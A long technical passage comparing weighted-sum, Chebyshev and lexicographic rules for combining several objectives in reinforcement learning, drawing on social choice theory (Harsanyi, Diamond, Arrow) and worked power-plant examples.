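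3. The outcome (4, 0) ties on both objectives with a 40% chance of (10, 0) and a 60% chance of (0, 0). So $W(4,0) = 0.4\,W(10,0)$, and likewise $W(0,4) = 0.4\,W(0,10)$.
4. Putting these together, $W(4,4) = 0.4\,W(10,0) + 0.4\,W(0,10)$. Any other pair of scores works the same way, with $W(10,0)$ and $W(0,10)$ as the weights on the two full ranges.

The general proof doesn't need these particular outcomes. Under Pareto indifference, overall value depends only on the value vector. The axioms then ensure that when we mix two lotteries, their value vectors and their overall values mix in the same proportions. Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property.

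Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, note that Pareto indifference alone allows weights of any sign, and that adding the strong Pareto condition lets us choose positive ones. Pitis deliberately assumes only Pareto indifference, so that the overall ranking can give a sociopath's preferences negative weight. The weights also may not be unique. If revenue always rises and falls with output, any split of the weight between them gives the same ranking.

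Any rule that isn't a weighted sum violates at least one of the premises. The Chebyshev rule violates a different one depending on whether it averages before or after scoring. With ideal point (10, 10) and equal weights, policies A and B tie, each with a shortfall of 10, so mixture independence requires a coin toss between them to tie with both. But if the rule averages first, the toss has a shortfall of 5. If it scores each episode and then averages, it satisfies the expected-utility axioms but violates Pareto indifference. A toss between (10, 10) and (0, 0) then has an average shortfall of 5, while a toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) has an average shortfall of 10, even though both tosses average 5 on each objective. A lexicographic order of value vectors violates only continuity.

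### An ordinary reward

Linear scalarization also makes the agent's problem much easier. The designer can apply the weights to the reward at each step,

$$r_w(s,a) = \sum_i w_i \, r_i(s,a),$$

and the expected discounted total of $r_w$ is exactly the weighted sum of the policy's values. In the two-step example from Roijers and colleagues, where scoring each step by the Chebyshev rule turned a perfect 0 into −3.03, weights of one half give 1.5 for each step. That adds up to 3, which is also the score of the total (3, 3).

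So the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and the standard *Bellman equation* describes the best it can do from each state $s$:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r_w(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$. The equation splits value into immediate reward and discounted future value, and a non-linear rule for whole episodes breaks this split. With a weighted sum, past rewards add the same amount to every option still open, so they can't change which is best, and the agent doesn't need to keep running totals. As in any finite single-reward problem, some optimal policy is therefore deterministic and *stationary*, meaning it uses the same rule at every step. Randomising can't improve on it, because the weighted sum of a mixture is the average of the weighted sums of its parts. For the same reason,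 weighted sums miss policies on non-convex parts of a Pareto front.

Pitis adds a condition, *dynamic consistency*, to the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. It requires the agent to rank tomorrow's actions today as it will rank them tomorrow. Pitis shows that a ranking that meets this condition and the axioms has a value function of the Bellman form. With several objectives, however, the argument holds only if they all share a discount factor.

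### The weighted sum against each condition

| Condition | Does the weighted sum meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and transitive ranking | Yes | Every policy gets a number |
| Strong Pareto | If all weights are positive | A gain with no loss raises the sum |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes, for scores | Each sum uses only that policy's scores |
| Separability | Yes | Equal scores cancel |
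| No dictatorial objective | If two weights are positive and scores can vary enough | A large enough loss elsewhere outweighs a gain |
| Anonymity | Only with equal weights | Otherwise swapping scores changes the sum |
| Same ranking after separate rescaling | No | Rescaling changes the exchange rates |

A zero weight costs the rule strong Pareto. With no weight on water, (4, 9) ties with (4, 4).

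The sum satisfies the version of independence that uses scores, but not Arrow's version, which uses only rankings. Halving the output scores can reverse the sum's order of A and C, even though it leaves the ranking on each objective unchanged.

If scores can be any number, a weighted sum with positive weights has no dictator, because a large enough loss on one objective can outweigh any gain on another. But suppose the plant's scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, with weights of 0.99 on output and 0.01 on water. One point of output adds 0.99 to the sum, while the whole range of water adds only 0.1, so output decides every comparison in which it differs. A designer can therefore create a dictator accidentally by choosing lopsided weights.

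Separability alone does not imply a plain weighted sum. *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark, 1980) shows that a continuous, increasing and separable rule adds up transformed scores, where each transformation can be any increasing function. For example, adding square roots gives policy A about 3.2 and policy C exactly 4, so it ranks C higher, while the plain sum ranks A higher. To justify a plain weighted sum, a designer also needs either the risk axioms or unit comparability.

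Suppose X = (6, 3) and Y = (4, 4), with equal weights. X's weighted sum is 4.5 and Y's is 4, so X ranks higher. Squaring the second score leaves the order on that objective unchanged, but the vectors become (6, 9) and (4, 16), with weighted sums of 7.5 and 10, so Y ranks higher. Tripling the second score would also have reversed the ranking, to 7.5 against 8. d'Aspremont (1994) points out in *Welfarism and Interpersonal Comparisons* that multiplying one party's scores while leaving the others unchanged is enough to cause this problem for the sum.

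Tripling an objective's scores only changes their unit, which a new weight can undo. Squaring them changes the relative size of gains within the objective, and no weight can correct that. For example, the steps from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4 were equal before squaring but become 1 and 7. Attitudes to risk can show which scale was right. If a sure 3 on water is as good as a coin toss between 2 and 4, the original scale fits better than the squared one, on which the sure outcome scores 9 and the toss averages 10. But the tie would also hold on the tripled scale. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms therefore determine the shape of each objective's scale, but not how many points of output a point of water is worth.

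### What the weights assert

With equal weights, a one-point loss on water exactly cancels a one-point gain on output at every level of both scores and, as Pitis stresses, in every state and under every policy. This is a strong assumption, and its plausibility depends on what a point represents.

Amartya Sen raised a similar objection to Harsanyi's argument about people: von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities represent how someone ranks gambles, and the axioms don't make them a measure of well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that the dispute is mostly about words, since before decision theory "well-being" probably didn't pick out one precise quantity that utility could fail to match. The question is less philosophical for an agent. If the designer scores pollution in milligrams, a coin toss between 0 and 20 milligrams has the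 same expected return as a certain 10. If 10 milligrams does the river little harm but 20 kills it, the designer should score the harm instead.

The proof by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also suggests how to find the weights. An analyst can give (0, 0) an overall value of 0 and (10, 10) a value of 1, then ask the operator what chance of (10, 10), with (0, 0) otherwise, would be as good as (10, 0) for certain. If she says 70%, the full range of output has a weight of 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for water. The analyst can check this by asking the same question about (0, 10), for which her answer should be 30%. If she says 10%, because a clean river next to an idle plant is of little use to her, no weights fit her preferences and she rejects one of Harsanyi's premises.

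The theorem doesn't supply these numbers. Harsanyi accepted in 1955 that different observers would use different weights. He later proposed choosing the utility scales so that the weights come out equal, but Mongin and Pivato object that no assumption of the theorem justifies this step. The philosopher John Broome has suggested that amounts of people's good get their meaning from our judgements about how to trade them off. Nebel, who quotes this view, rejects it and prefers to think there is some independent way to compare people. Broome's view seems more natural for megawatt-hours and milligrams than for people, because those units have no common measure until somebody sets a price. Where the objectives serve a further goal, as the minerals serve a mine's income, the market supplies the weights and a designer can get them wrong.

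### Diamond's objection

The best-known objection to Harsanyi's argument comes from Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). In Diamond's example, a government has one indivisible good to give to one of two people with equal claims to it. It can give the good to the first person, with utilities (1, 0), or toss a coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The expected sum is 1 either way, so the two policies are equally good under Harsanyi's rule. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a "fair shake". *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) uses the example of a single donor kidney and two patients who need it equally. Many people would hold a lottery and would think it wrong to just pick one patient. Their judgement conflicts with mixture independence, which implies that a toss between two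 equally good outcomes is as good as either.

A related complaint is that a sum can't rank a certain (5, 5) above a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). This complaint concerns how people end up, whereas Diamond's concerned their chances, and it conflicts with a different premise. Both people expect 5 in either case, so ranking the certain outcome higher violates Pareto indifference.

A rule that favours balance, such as adding square roots, can fix either problem but not both. If we average first, the toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) scores $\sqrt5 + \sqrt5 \approx 4.5$ and a certain (10, 0) scores about 3.2, which is what Diamond wanted, but the toss ties with a certain (5, 5). If we score each outcome first, (5, 5) beats the toss by 4.5 to 3.2, but the toss ties with a certain (10, 0). Mongin and Pivato describe this as a conflict between *ex ante* equality, which concerns prospects,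 and *ex post* equality, which concerns results.

They also give an example in which the second method selects a policy that is worse in expectation for both people. One policy leads to (9, 81) or (81, 9) with equal chance, and another to (25, 64) or (64, 25) with equal chance. The first policy gives each person the higher average, 45 against 44.5. Adding square roots in each outcome gives the first policy 12 and the second policy 13, so the method selects the second policy.

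Harsanyi had two replies to Diamond. The first was that a government should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. Sen answered that this begs the question, because Diamond's example tests whether the axioms are the right standard. Harsanyi's second reply was that birth and circumstance already distribute talents and needs at random, and he saw no reason to think an official coin toss fairer than this "great biological lottery". To those who still found the sum too insensitive to equality, he recommended giving up the Pareto premise and keeping the axioms of rational choice.

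Diamond's argument also seems to require the government to toss the coin forever, because after the coin gives the good to the first person, the case for tossing it again seems as strong as before. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, answer that the government should remember that the second person has had a chance. They replace mixture independence with a weaker symmetry condition and a preference for randomising, and prove that overall value is then a quadratic function of the utilities. The product $u_1 u_2$ is a simple case.

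Suppose the first person has won a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). If the government starts afresh, (10, 0) has a product of 0 and another toss has a product of 25, so it tosses again. If it also counts the outcome that didn't happen, giving the first person the good yields average utilities of (5, 5) and a product of 25. Tossing again changes the averages to (2.5, 7.5), with a product of 18.75, so the government gives the first person the good. The reply works, but it requires an agent to keep a record of past lotteries in its state.

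### When the parties are objectives

Diamond's own example is hardly an objection when objectives replace people. Epstein and Segal quote the judge in the trial of a seaman called Holmes, who helped to put passengers out of an overloaded longboat in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, because no other method would put people with equal rights "upon an equal footing". Output and clean water have no rights, so an operator who considers policies A and B equally good wrongs nobody by choosing A outright, and a coin toss would only make the plant harder to predict. The objection does apply when each objective stands for a person, as in the job-rotation problem, where each worker's dose of the toxin was a separate objective.

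The complaint about (5, 5) is stronger, though not as a point about fairness. Sometimes it only shows that the scores are badly scaled. On the biologist's scale, a half-clean river is worth 7, so the certain outcome should be scored (5, 7). That sums to 12, while the toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) still averages 10, so the plain sum now favors the certain outcome, as the critic wanted.

Rescaling doesn't help when the value of one objective depends on the level of another. For example, a laboratory might use an agent to design drugs, scoring each from 0 to 10 on effectiveness and on safety. One policy produces, with equal probability, an effective but deadly drug, (10, 0), or a harmless placebo, (0, 10). Another produces, with equal probability, a perfect drug, (10, 10), or a poison with no benefit, (0, 0). Both policies average 5 on each objective, so Pareto indifference requires ranking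 them equally, yet only the second ever produces a drug that a doctor could prescribe. Pareto indifference is hard to reject when each score represents a different person's welfare, because if neither person minds which lottery they face, it isn't clear on whose behalf anyone could object. Here, the laboratory can object on its own behalf because it wants drugs that are both effective and safe.

Defenders of the sum reply that if a lottery has some benefit that the scores leave out, we should describe the outcomes more fully. Bradley and Stefánsson trace this reply to Broome in the debate about fairness. The laboratory could add a third objective that scores 10 for a drug that is both safe and effective and 0 otherwise. The two policies then no longer tie on every objective, and a weighted sum can rank the second one higher. But the designer has to foresee each such interaction and give it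 its own objective. When the interaction is between totals that build up over an episode, as with a monthly dose, the new reward depends on those totals, so the agent still has to track them.

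## The case for minimising the worst shortfall

The Chebyshev rule can give the drug laboratory the ranking it wanted without a third objective, because with equal weights it judges each drug by its weaker property. If the laboratory scores each drug before averaging, the policy that sometimes produces a perfect drug ranks above the one that never produces a usable drug. (If the laboratory averages first, the two policies tie.)

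### From a sum to a maximum

Operations researchers have used the rule since the 1970s, often to show a decision-maker a few different compromises and then search near the ones she likes. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, brought it into reinforcement learning. They present it as the extreme member of a family of distances between a policy's value vector and the ideal point. In one version, the family is

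$$d_p(\mathbf{V}) = \Big( \sum_i \big[ w_i (z_i - V_i) \big]^p \Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \ge 1.$$

With $p = 1$ the distance is a weighted sum of the shortfalls, which ranks policies exactly as linear scalarization does. As $p$ grows, the largest shortfall counts for more, and in the limit only the largest counts. For the power plant with weights of 1 and $p = 1$, policy A at (10, 0) is closer to the ideal than policy C at (4, 4), with a distance of 10 compared with 12. At $p = 2$ C is closer, with a distance of about 8.5 compared with 10 for A, and in the limit the distances are 6 for C and 10 for A.

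Minimising the largest weighted shortfall is the same as maximising the smallest of the numbers $-w_i(z_i - V_i)$. So the Chebyshev rule is maximin applied after the designer has given each objective a new zero, $z_i$, and a new unit, set by $w_i$.

### Why any policy on the front can come first

The main attraction of the rule is a short theorem. Suppose the value vector $\mathbf{y}$ lies on the Pareto front and the ideal point is strictly higher than $\mathbf{y}$ on every objective. Set the weights to

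$$w_i = \frac{1}{z_i - y_i}.$$

1. Each weighted shortfall of $\mathbf{y}$ is now exactly 1, so its score is 1.
2. Suppose another available vector $\mathbf{v}$ scores 1 or less. Then $z_i - v_i \le z_i - y_i$ for every $i$, so $\mathbf{v}$ is at least as high as $\mathbf{y}$ on every objective.
3. Nothing available dominates $\mathbf{y}$, so $\mathbf{v}$ must equal $\mathbf{y}$.

So only $\mathbf{y}$ ranks first. The proof does not depend on the shape of the front. For policy C, the recipe gives weights of 1/6, so C scores 1 while A and B score about 1.67.

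With two objectives, the vectors that score 1 or less fill a rectangle with $\mathbf{y}$ at its lower left corner and the ideal point inside it. However far the front bends inwards around $\mathbf{y}$, it can't enter the rectangle, because any other vector there would dominate $\mathbf{y}$.

The ideal point has to be *strictly* higher than the best available scores. Suppose the operator allows coin tosses between A and B and sets the ideal point at (10, 10). Then no positive weights put A first, because A's largest weighted shortfall is on water, and a small enough chance of B reduces it while adding only a tiny shortfall on output. With an ideal point of (10.1, 10.1), weights of 10 on output and about 0.1 on water put A first. This is why most versions of the rule add a small constant to the best available scores.

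Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, give the corresponding result for whole sets of policies. If we try all positive weights, the policies that minimise the worst weighted shortfall, ties included, are exactly the *weakly Pareto-optimal* ones, meaning those that no available policy beats on every objective. This holds whether or not the agent may randomise. However, the theorem concerns exact minimisers, which a learning algorithm may not find. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, build an algorithm on the same result but note that finding even a weakly Pareto-optimal policy is NP-hard when the problem isn't convex, as with neural networks. They settle for policies that no small adjustment improves on every objective.

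The Chebyshev weights also give the designer finer control than the weights in a sum. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* that, under mild conditions, the best solution's weighted shortfalls are all equal. (Many papers use this older spelling of Chebyshev.) Suppose the plant may mix A and B in any proportion, the ideal point is (10, 10) and the weights add up to 1. The best mixture is then worth $(10w_1, 10w_2)$, so weights of 0.51 and 0.49 give (5.1, 4.9). With the same weights, a weighted sum chooses only A, and swapping them makes it choose only B. At equal weights all the mixtures tie, so the designer can't use the sum to select a particular one. Qiu and colleagues count this as a reason to use the Chebyshev rule even where a weighted sum could reach the whole front.

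### Learning with moving weights

Standard algorithms can't minimise the Chebyshev score of a whole policy directly. Qiu and colleagues get round this by rewriting the maximum as a contest:

$$\max_i \, w_i(z_i - V_i) = \max_{\mathbf{q}} \sum_i q_i \, w_i (z_i - V_i),$$

where the $q_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the largest value on the right comes from putting all of $\mathbf{q}$ on the largest weighted shortfall. For any fixed $\mathbf{q}$, the right-hand side is a weighted sum, which an ordinary algorithm can handle. Their method therefore repeats three steps:

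- It finds a good policy for the current weights $q_i w_i$.
- It raises $q_i$ on the objectives with large weighted shortfalls and lowers it on the others.
- It updates an estimate of the best available score on each objective, using one extra learner per objective, because the ideal point depends on those scores.

At the end, the algorithm returns a random mixture of all the policies it found. On the plant with equal weights, it might start with A, shift weight to water because A scores 0 there, switch to B, shift weight back to output, and keep alternating. The mixture approaches half A and half B, which has value (5, 5). The number of episodes needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

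The result is a mixture, so the method works only for agents that may randomise. Qiu and colleagues leave the deterministic case open. They also show that weighted sums already reach the whole front when the agent may randomise, so the theorem about recovering policies such as C matters most in the deterministic case, which their algorithm doesn't cover.

### Ties, and a small penalty that breaks them

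With positive weights, the rule satisfies weak Pareto. If one policy is better than another on every objective, all its shortfalls are smaller, so the largest one is too. But the rule violates strong Pareto. With ideal point (10, 10) and equal weights, (4, 4) and (4, 7) both have a largest shortfall of 6, so they tie even though the second scores three points higher on clean water.

A more extreme case uses numbers from Qiu and colleagues. One action scores 0.8 on the first objective and 0.7 on the second, the best available score on each. Another scores 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose the ideal point lies 0.01 above the best score on each objective. If the first weight is at least 51 times the second, the largest weighted shortfall for both actions comes from the unavoidable 0.01 on the first objective, so they tie. The agent might then choose the second action, which is no better on the first objective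 and 0.5 worse on the second.

The usual repair is the *augmented* Chebyshev rule, which adds a small penalty on the total shortfall:

$$f_{\text{aug}}(\mathbf{V}) = \max_i \, w_i (z_i - V_i) + \rho \sum_i (z_i - V_i), \qquad \rho > 0.$$

If one policy dominates another, its largest weighted shortfall is no greater and its total shortfall is strictly smaller, so it ranks higher. With $\rho = 0.01$ and weights of 1, (4, 7) scores 6.09 and ranks above (4, 4), which scores 6.12. The small extra term in the formula that Roijers and colleagues use ensures this ranking, and it also produced the hundredths in their two-step example.

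The penalty also permits a few trades that the plain rule forbids. The plain rule ranks (5, 5) above (4.99, 9) because the worst shortfall of (5, 5) is smaller by 0.01. With $\rho = 0.01$, the augmented rule reverses this ranking, because it allows a loss on the worst objective in return for a gain more than 101 times as large on the other. Most operators would probably welcome this. But a large $\rho$ makes the rule behave like a sum, and policies such as C can then no longer come first.

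### When one objective is beyond help

Separability fails too, with more serious consequences. Suppose policies X and Y score (6, 3) and (4, 4), with ideal scores of 10 and equal weights. Y ranks higher because its largest shortfall is 6 and X's is 7. Suppose the operator also scores the plant on quietness, and both policies score 2 because of a motorway next door. Both then have a largest shortfall of 8, so they tie. If both had scored 9 on quietness, Y would still have ranked higher.

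The motorway makes most of the operator's other choices irrelevant, because any two policies that score at least 2 on output and water now tie, including (4, 4) and (9, 9). A weighted sum with positive weights would still rank (9, 9) above (4, 4).

Under the plain rule, an objective on which two policies score the same can turn a preference between them into a tie but can't reverse it. Under the augmented rule, such an objective can also reverse the preference. With $\rho = 0.01$ and both policies scoring 9 on quietness, Y beats X by 6.13 to 7.12 (lower is better). If both score 2, X beats Y by 8.19 to 8.20, because the largest shortfalls are equal and X has the smaller total.

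The designer can also fix both failures by applying leximin to the weighted shortfalls, which satisfies strong Pareto and separability. However, like a lexicographic order, leximin gives a ranking but no single continuous score for an algorithm to minimise.

### What the shortfalls must mean

Like leximin, the Chebyshev rule needs level comparability, but it compares weighted shortfalls instead of raw scores. The designer doesn't have to say how much worse one shortfall is than another. Squaring every weighted shortfall would turn X's 7 into 49 and Y's 6 into 36, but Y would still rank higher.

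Adding 2 to only the water scores doesn't change the ranking under any weighted sum, but it can change the Chebyshev ranking. X becomes (6, 5) and Y becomes (4, 6). X's worst shortfall is now 5 and Y's is 6, so X ranks higher. The operator can prevent this change by also raising the ideal score for water by 2.

Squaring the shortfalls can also change which option ranks higher if the designer scores each episode before averaging. An even chance of a shortfall of 0 or 10 averages 5, which is better than a certain shortfall of 6. After squaring, the average is 50, which is worse than 36. So the drug laboratory must know how bad each shortfall is, not only which is worse.

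### An ideal point that depends on the options

If the designer fixes the ideal point in advance, the rule satisfies the version of independence that uses scores, because each policy's score depends only on its own value vector. But if no policy can score above 2 on quietness, as in the motorway example, an ideal of 10 is pointless, and an ideal of 2 would make the operator's other choices matter again. So it seems natural to set the ideal for each objective to the best available score, as Qiu and colleagues do.

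Independence then fails. Suppose the operator has X = (6, 3), Y = (4, 4) and a third policy, with equal weights.

| Third policy | Ideal point | Largest shortfall of X | Largest shortfall of Y | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | (6, 4) | 1 | 2 | X |
| (0, 9) | (6, 9) | 6 | 5 | Y |

The third policy never ranks first, but its presence determines which of the other two does. This problem is milder than with rescaling by range, where a policy that spilled toxic waste could change the order of A and C. When we minimise the worst shortfall, a terrible policy has no effect unless it scores higher than every other policy on some objective.

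This happens to learning agents during training. In the algorithm of Van Moffaert and colleagues, the reference point is the best value seen so far on each objective, plus a constant. An agent that has discovered X and Y ranks X higher. If it then finds a policy worth (0, 9), which it has no reason to use, it switches to Y.

A well-known theory of bargaining has the same dependence and suggests a defence of it. In 1975 the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a solution for two parties who can reach an agreement or walk away. It gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. When the parties can randomise, the Chebyshev rule selects the same agreement if the ideal point holds each party's best outcome and each weight is 1 divided by that party's largest possible gain. Suppose a shutdown is worth (0, 0) and the plant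 can mix A and B. The solution is (5, 5), half the maximum for each objective. If a new policy worth (0, 20) becomes available, the solution moves to (5, 10), which is again half of each maximum.

John Nash's solution to the same problem satisfies a form of independence under which removing options the parties didn't choose can't change the outcome. Kalai and Smorodinsky gave that up in favour of *monotonicity*, which requires that if new options let one party get more at every level of the other's payoff, that party must not end up worse off. Their view is plausible for people, since someone who gets 4 out of a possible 9 may have a complaint that someone who gets 4 out of a possible 4 does not. It is harder to apply to a river, which is equally polluted at a score of 4 whatever the other policies could have achieved.

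For objectives, then, a fixed ideal point seems better, but the choice of point can change the ranking. With ideal point (10, 10), Y's largest shortfall is 6 and X's is 7, so Y ranks higher. If the operator raises the ideal for output to 12, X's largest shortfall stays at 7 and Y's rises to 8, so X ranks higher. A designer who sets an objective's ideal score at a generous round number therefore gives that objective more priority, perhaps without meaning to.

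### Smoothing the corner

A maximum has corners. When the largest shortfall passes from one objective to another, the slope of the score changes abruptly, which slows down methods that improve a policy by following the slope. Lin and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation. In the notation used here, it is

$$f_\mu(\mathbf{V}) = \mu \log \sum_i \exp\!\Big( \frac{w_i(z_i - V_i)}{\mu} \Big), \qquad \mu > 0.$$

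Exponentials exaggerate differences, so the largest shortfall dominates the sum when $\mu$ is small. With $m$ objectives, the smooth score exceeds the true maximum by at most $\mu \log m$. For convex problems, smoothing reduces the number of steps needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ from the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$. When Lin and colleagues trained one network on three image tasks, it did 5.7% worse than separate networks under the plain rule and 8.5% better than them under the smooth one.

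Smoothing also changes which conditions the rule meets. The table assumes positive weights and a fixed ideal point.

| Condition | Plain | Augmented | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong Pareto | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separability | No | No | Yes |
| Needs only the order of the weighted shortfalls | Yes | No | No |
| Can put any deterministic policy on the front first | Yes | If $\rho$ is small enough | If $\mu$ is small enough |

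Strong Pareto holds because every shortfall now affects the score. With $\mu = 1$ and weights of 1, (4, 7) scores 6.05 and (4, 4) scores 6.69, so they no longer tie. Separability holds because the logarithm doesn't affect the order, so the rule ranks policies by a sum of exponentials, one per objective, and equal terms cancel. In the motorway example, Y beats X whatever score they share on quietness. The smooth rule therefore belongs to the family that Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark described, in which the designer transforms each score and adds up the results.

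The designer can no longer ignore the sizes of the shortfalls. With $\mu = 1$, C beats A. If the operator divides all the scores and ideals by 20 without changing $\mu$, A beats C, although nothing about the plant has changed. The effect is the same as raising $\mu$ to 20, where C scores about 19.9 and A about 19.5. At such high values the rule is close to a weighted sum, and it stops reaching the parts of the front that weighted sums miss.

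The formula for the slope in Lin and colleagues shows what the smooth rule does between these extremes. Near any given policy it acts like a weighted sum, with weights proportional to

$$w_i \exp\!\Big( \frac{w_i(z_i - V_i)}{\mu} \Big).$$

At (4, 4), with $\mu = 1$ and weights of 1, a small gain in output is worth as much as an equal gain in water. At (4, 7), where output is 6 points short and water is 3 points short, the gain in output is worth about 20 times as much. This suits a designer who wants the exchange rate between output and water to vary with the state of the river. The plain Chebyshev rule is stricter and rules out every trade that makes the worst shortfall worse.

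### A plan that the agent later rejects

None of these variants removes a problem that arises when an agent makes several decisions in a row. Rodriguez-Soto illustrates it with an environment with two decision states. The first state has only one action, which earns (1, 0) and leads to the second. In the second, the agent chooses between action L, which earns (2, 20), and R, which earns (3, 1), and the episode ends. Rewards are not discounted. The reference point is (3.5, 20) and the weights are 1 and 1/19.

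| Choice | Value from the first state | Largest weighted gap | Value from the second state | Largest weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | (3, 20) | 0.5 | (2, 20) | 1.5 |
| R | (4, 1) | 1 | (3, 1) | 1 |

The plan to take L is better from the first state, but R is better one step later, even though the agent has learned nothing new and the rule, the weights and the reference point are the same.

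The reversal doesn't depend on using (3.5, 20), which is not a true ideal point because R reaches 4 on the first objective and the formula counts the extra half point as a gap. With ideal point (4, 20) and a second weight of 1.1/19, L has the smaller worst weighted shortfall from the first state (1 against 1.1), and R has the smaller one from the second (1.1 against 2). Randomising doesn't remove the disagreement between the two states either. With these numbers, the best plan takes L about 52% of the time from the first state and about 5% of the time from the second.

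This reversal, which can't happen under a weighted sum, occurs because the agent stops counting the point it has already earned. At the start, the agent counted that point toward the first objective, so it could plan to concentrate on the second. In the second state, it considers only future rewards, so the first objective appears neglected.

The algorithm of Van Moffaert and colleagues applies the rule afresh in every state, to estimates of future reward. With the ideal point held at (4, 20), it would choose R in the second state and finish with a total of (4, 1), which its own rule ranks below (3, 20). An agent that replans without foreseeing this reversal can do worse still. If it can lock in L in the first state by giving up 0.05 on the first objective, it will do so, because (2.95, 20) has a largest weighted shortfall of 1.05, compared with 1.1 for R. If it can then undo the lock in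 the second state by giving up another 0.5, it will do that too, because R after this loss has a shortfall of 1.5, compared with 2 for L. Its total is then (3.45, 1), but it would have received (4, 1) if it had neither locked in L nor undone the lock.

Here the agent can avoid the problem by remembering what it has earned, or equivalently by subtracting it from the ideal point. After the first step the target becomes (3, 20), and the agent chooses L as planned, because L's worst shortfall is 1 and R's is 1.1. This always works if the designer scores each episode and then averages the scores, because that version of the rule satisfies the expected-utility axioms. If the designer averages the rewards first and then scores the average, the agent may still abandon its plan after a chance event. Once a coin toss between A and B has chosen A, going ahead has a worst shortfall of 10, while tossing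 again has one of 5. The agent therefore tosses forever, like the government in Diamond's example, and never starts the plant.

An agent can also commit to the plan it made at the start. Most algorithms implicitly rely on this commitment, since they evaluate policies only from the initial state. Rodriguez-Soto points out that such an algorithm can't distinguish a policy that is best in every state from one that is best only from the initial state. It also doesn't warn the designer when no policy is best in every state, which might be a reason to reconsider the rule.

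A similar reversal can occur without the Chebyshev rule's corners. In the same environment, Rodriguez-Soto finds one with the smooth rule $\sqrt{V_1^2 + 1} + V_2/20$, which increases with both scores. Under this rule, R is slightly better from the first state (4.17 to 4.16), and L is better from the second (3.24 to 3.21). For rules that average first, the paper guarantees a policy that is best from every state only when the rule is an increasing function of a weighted sum, plus an optional constant. But any such function ranks value vectors exactly as the weighted sum does.

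## The case for strict priorities among objectives

Like a weighted sum, a lexicographic order avoids this reversal, because the rewards an agent has already collected can't change how its remaining options rank. If the first objective has priority in Rodriguez-Soto's environment, R beats L both at the start, with (4, 1) against (3, 20), and one step later, with (3, 1) against (2, 20). More generally, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) prove in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that any finite problem with discounting has a deterministic, stationary policy that is lexicographically best from every state.

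### Priorities instead of exchange rates

The designer of a lexicographic rule has to say that safety comes before output, but doesn't have to say how much output a given amount of safety is worth. According to *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025), users find it much easier to order objectives than to give them numeric weights. But some sets of objectives have no obvious order. Only two of the four objectives in that work had a natural order, so its experiments used two different orders.

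The usual alternatives to a lexicographic rule for safety are penalizing risk and constraining it. Shakerinava and colleagues compare all three on a journey past a danger zone, where cost is the path's length and risk is the length inside the zone. The penalty leads to a short path that clips the zone, and a constraint allows the same path unless the limit on risk is zero. The lexicographic rule leads to a path around the zone. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) add in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a designer must know what level of safety is attainable to set a constraint, whereas a lexicographic rule makes safety as high as possible without that knowledge.

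The rule also requires only knowing which policy is ahead on each objective. Squaring the second score reversed the weighted sum's ranking of X = (6, 3) and Y = (4, 4), but the lexicographic order ranks X higher either way. This applies to value vectors, which are already averages, and changing the scores before averaging can still change the ranking. If the first objective scores pollution in milligrams, the earlier coin toss between 0 and 20 ties with a guaranteed 10, and the next objective breaks the tie. If it scores harm to the river instead, the guaranteed 10 ranks higher regardless of the other objectives.

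### The conditions it meets

| Condition | Does the order meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and transitive ranking | Yes | Two different vectors always have a first difference |
| Strong Pareto | Yes | A dominating policy is ahead at that difference |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes, even with rankings alone | It uses only the two policies' order on each objective |
| Separability | Yes | It skips objectives that tie |
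| Same ranking after separate rescaling | Yes | Rescaling preserves the order on each objective |
| No dictatorial objective | No | The first objective decides whenever it differs |
| Anonymity | No | Swapping scores can change the ranking |
| Continuity | No | A tiny change in the first score can reverse the ranking |

The lexicographic order violates only one of Arrow's five conditions, the ban on dictators. Under strong Pareto, no other kind of rule that uses only rankings satisfies the remaining four.

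Objectives don't need protection from a dictator as voters do. If the first objective is "do not kill", many people would object more to a rule that lets other objectives override it than to one that makes it a dictator. Under a weighted sum with positive weights, enough megawatt-hours can outweigh a death. Shakerinava et al. and Skalse et al. both use the example of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, in which a robot's duty not to harm people comes before everything else.

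A plant can rarely guarantee that nobody will die, so its safety score, which comes first in the order, is usually a probability. Suppose that running at full output has a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing someone, and that a shutdown has a risk of 0.9 in a million. A strict order requires the shutdown, and would even if the risks differed only in the twelfth decimal place. People who drive to work accept larger risks for ordinary benefits, so a strict order doesn't describe what they want.

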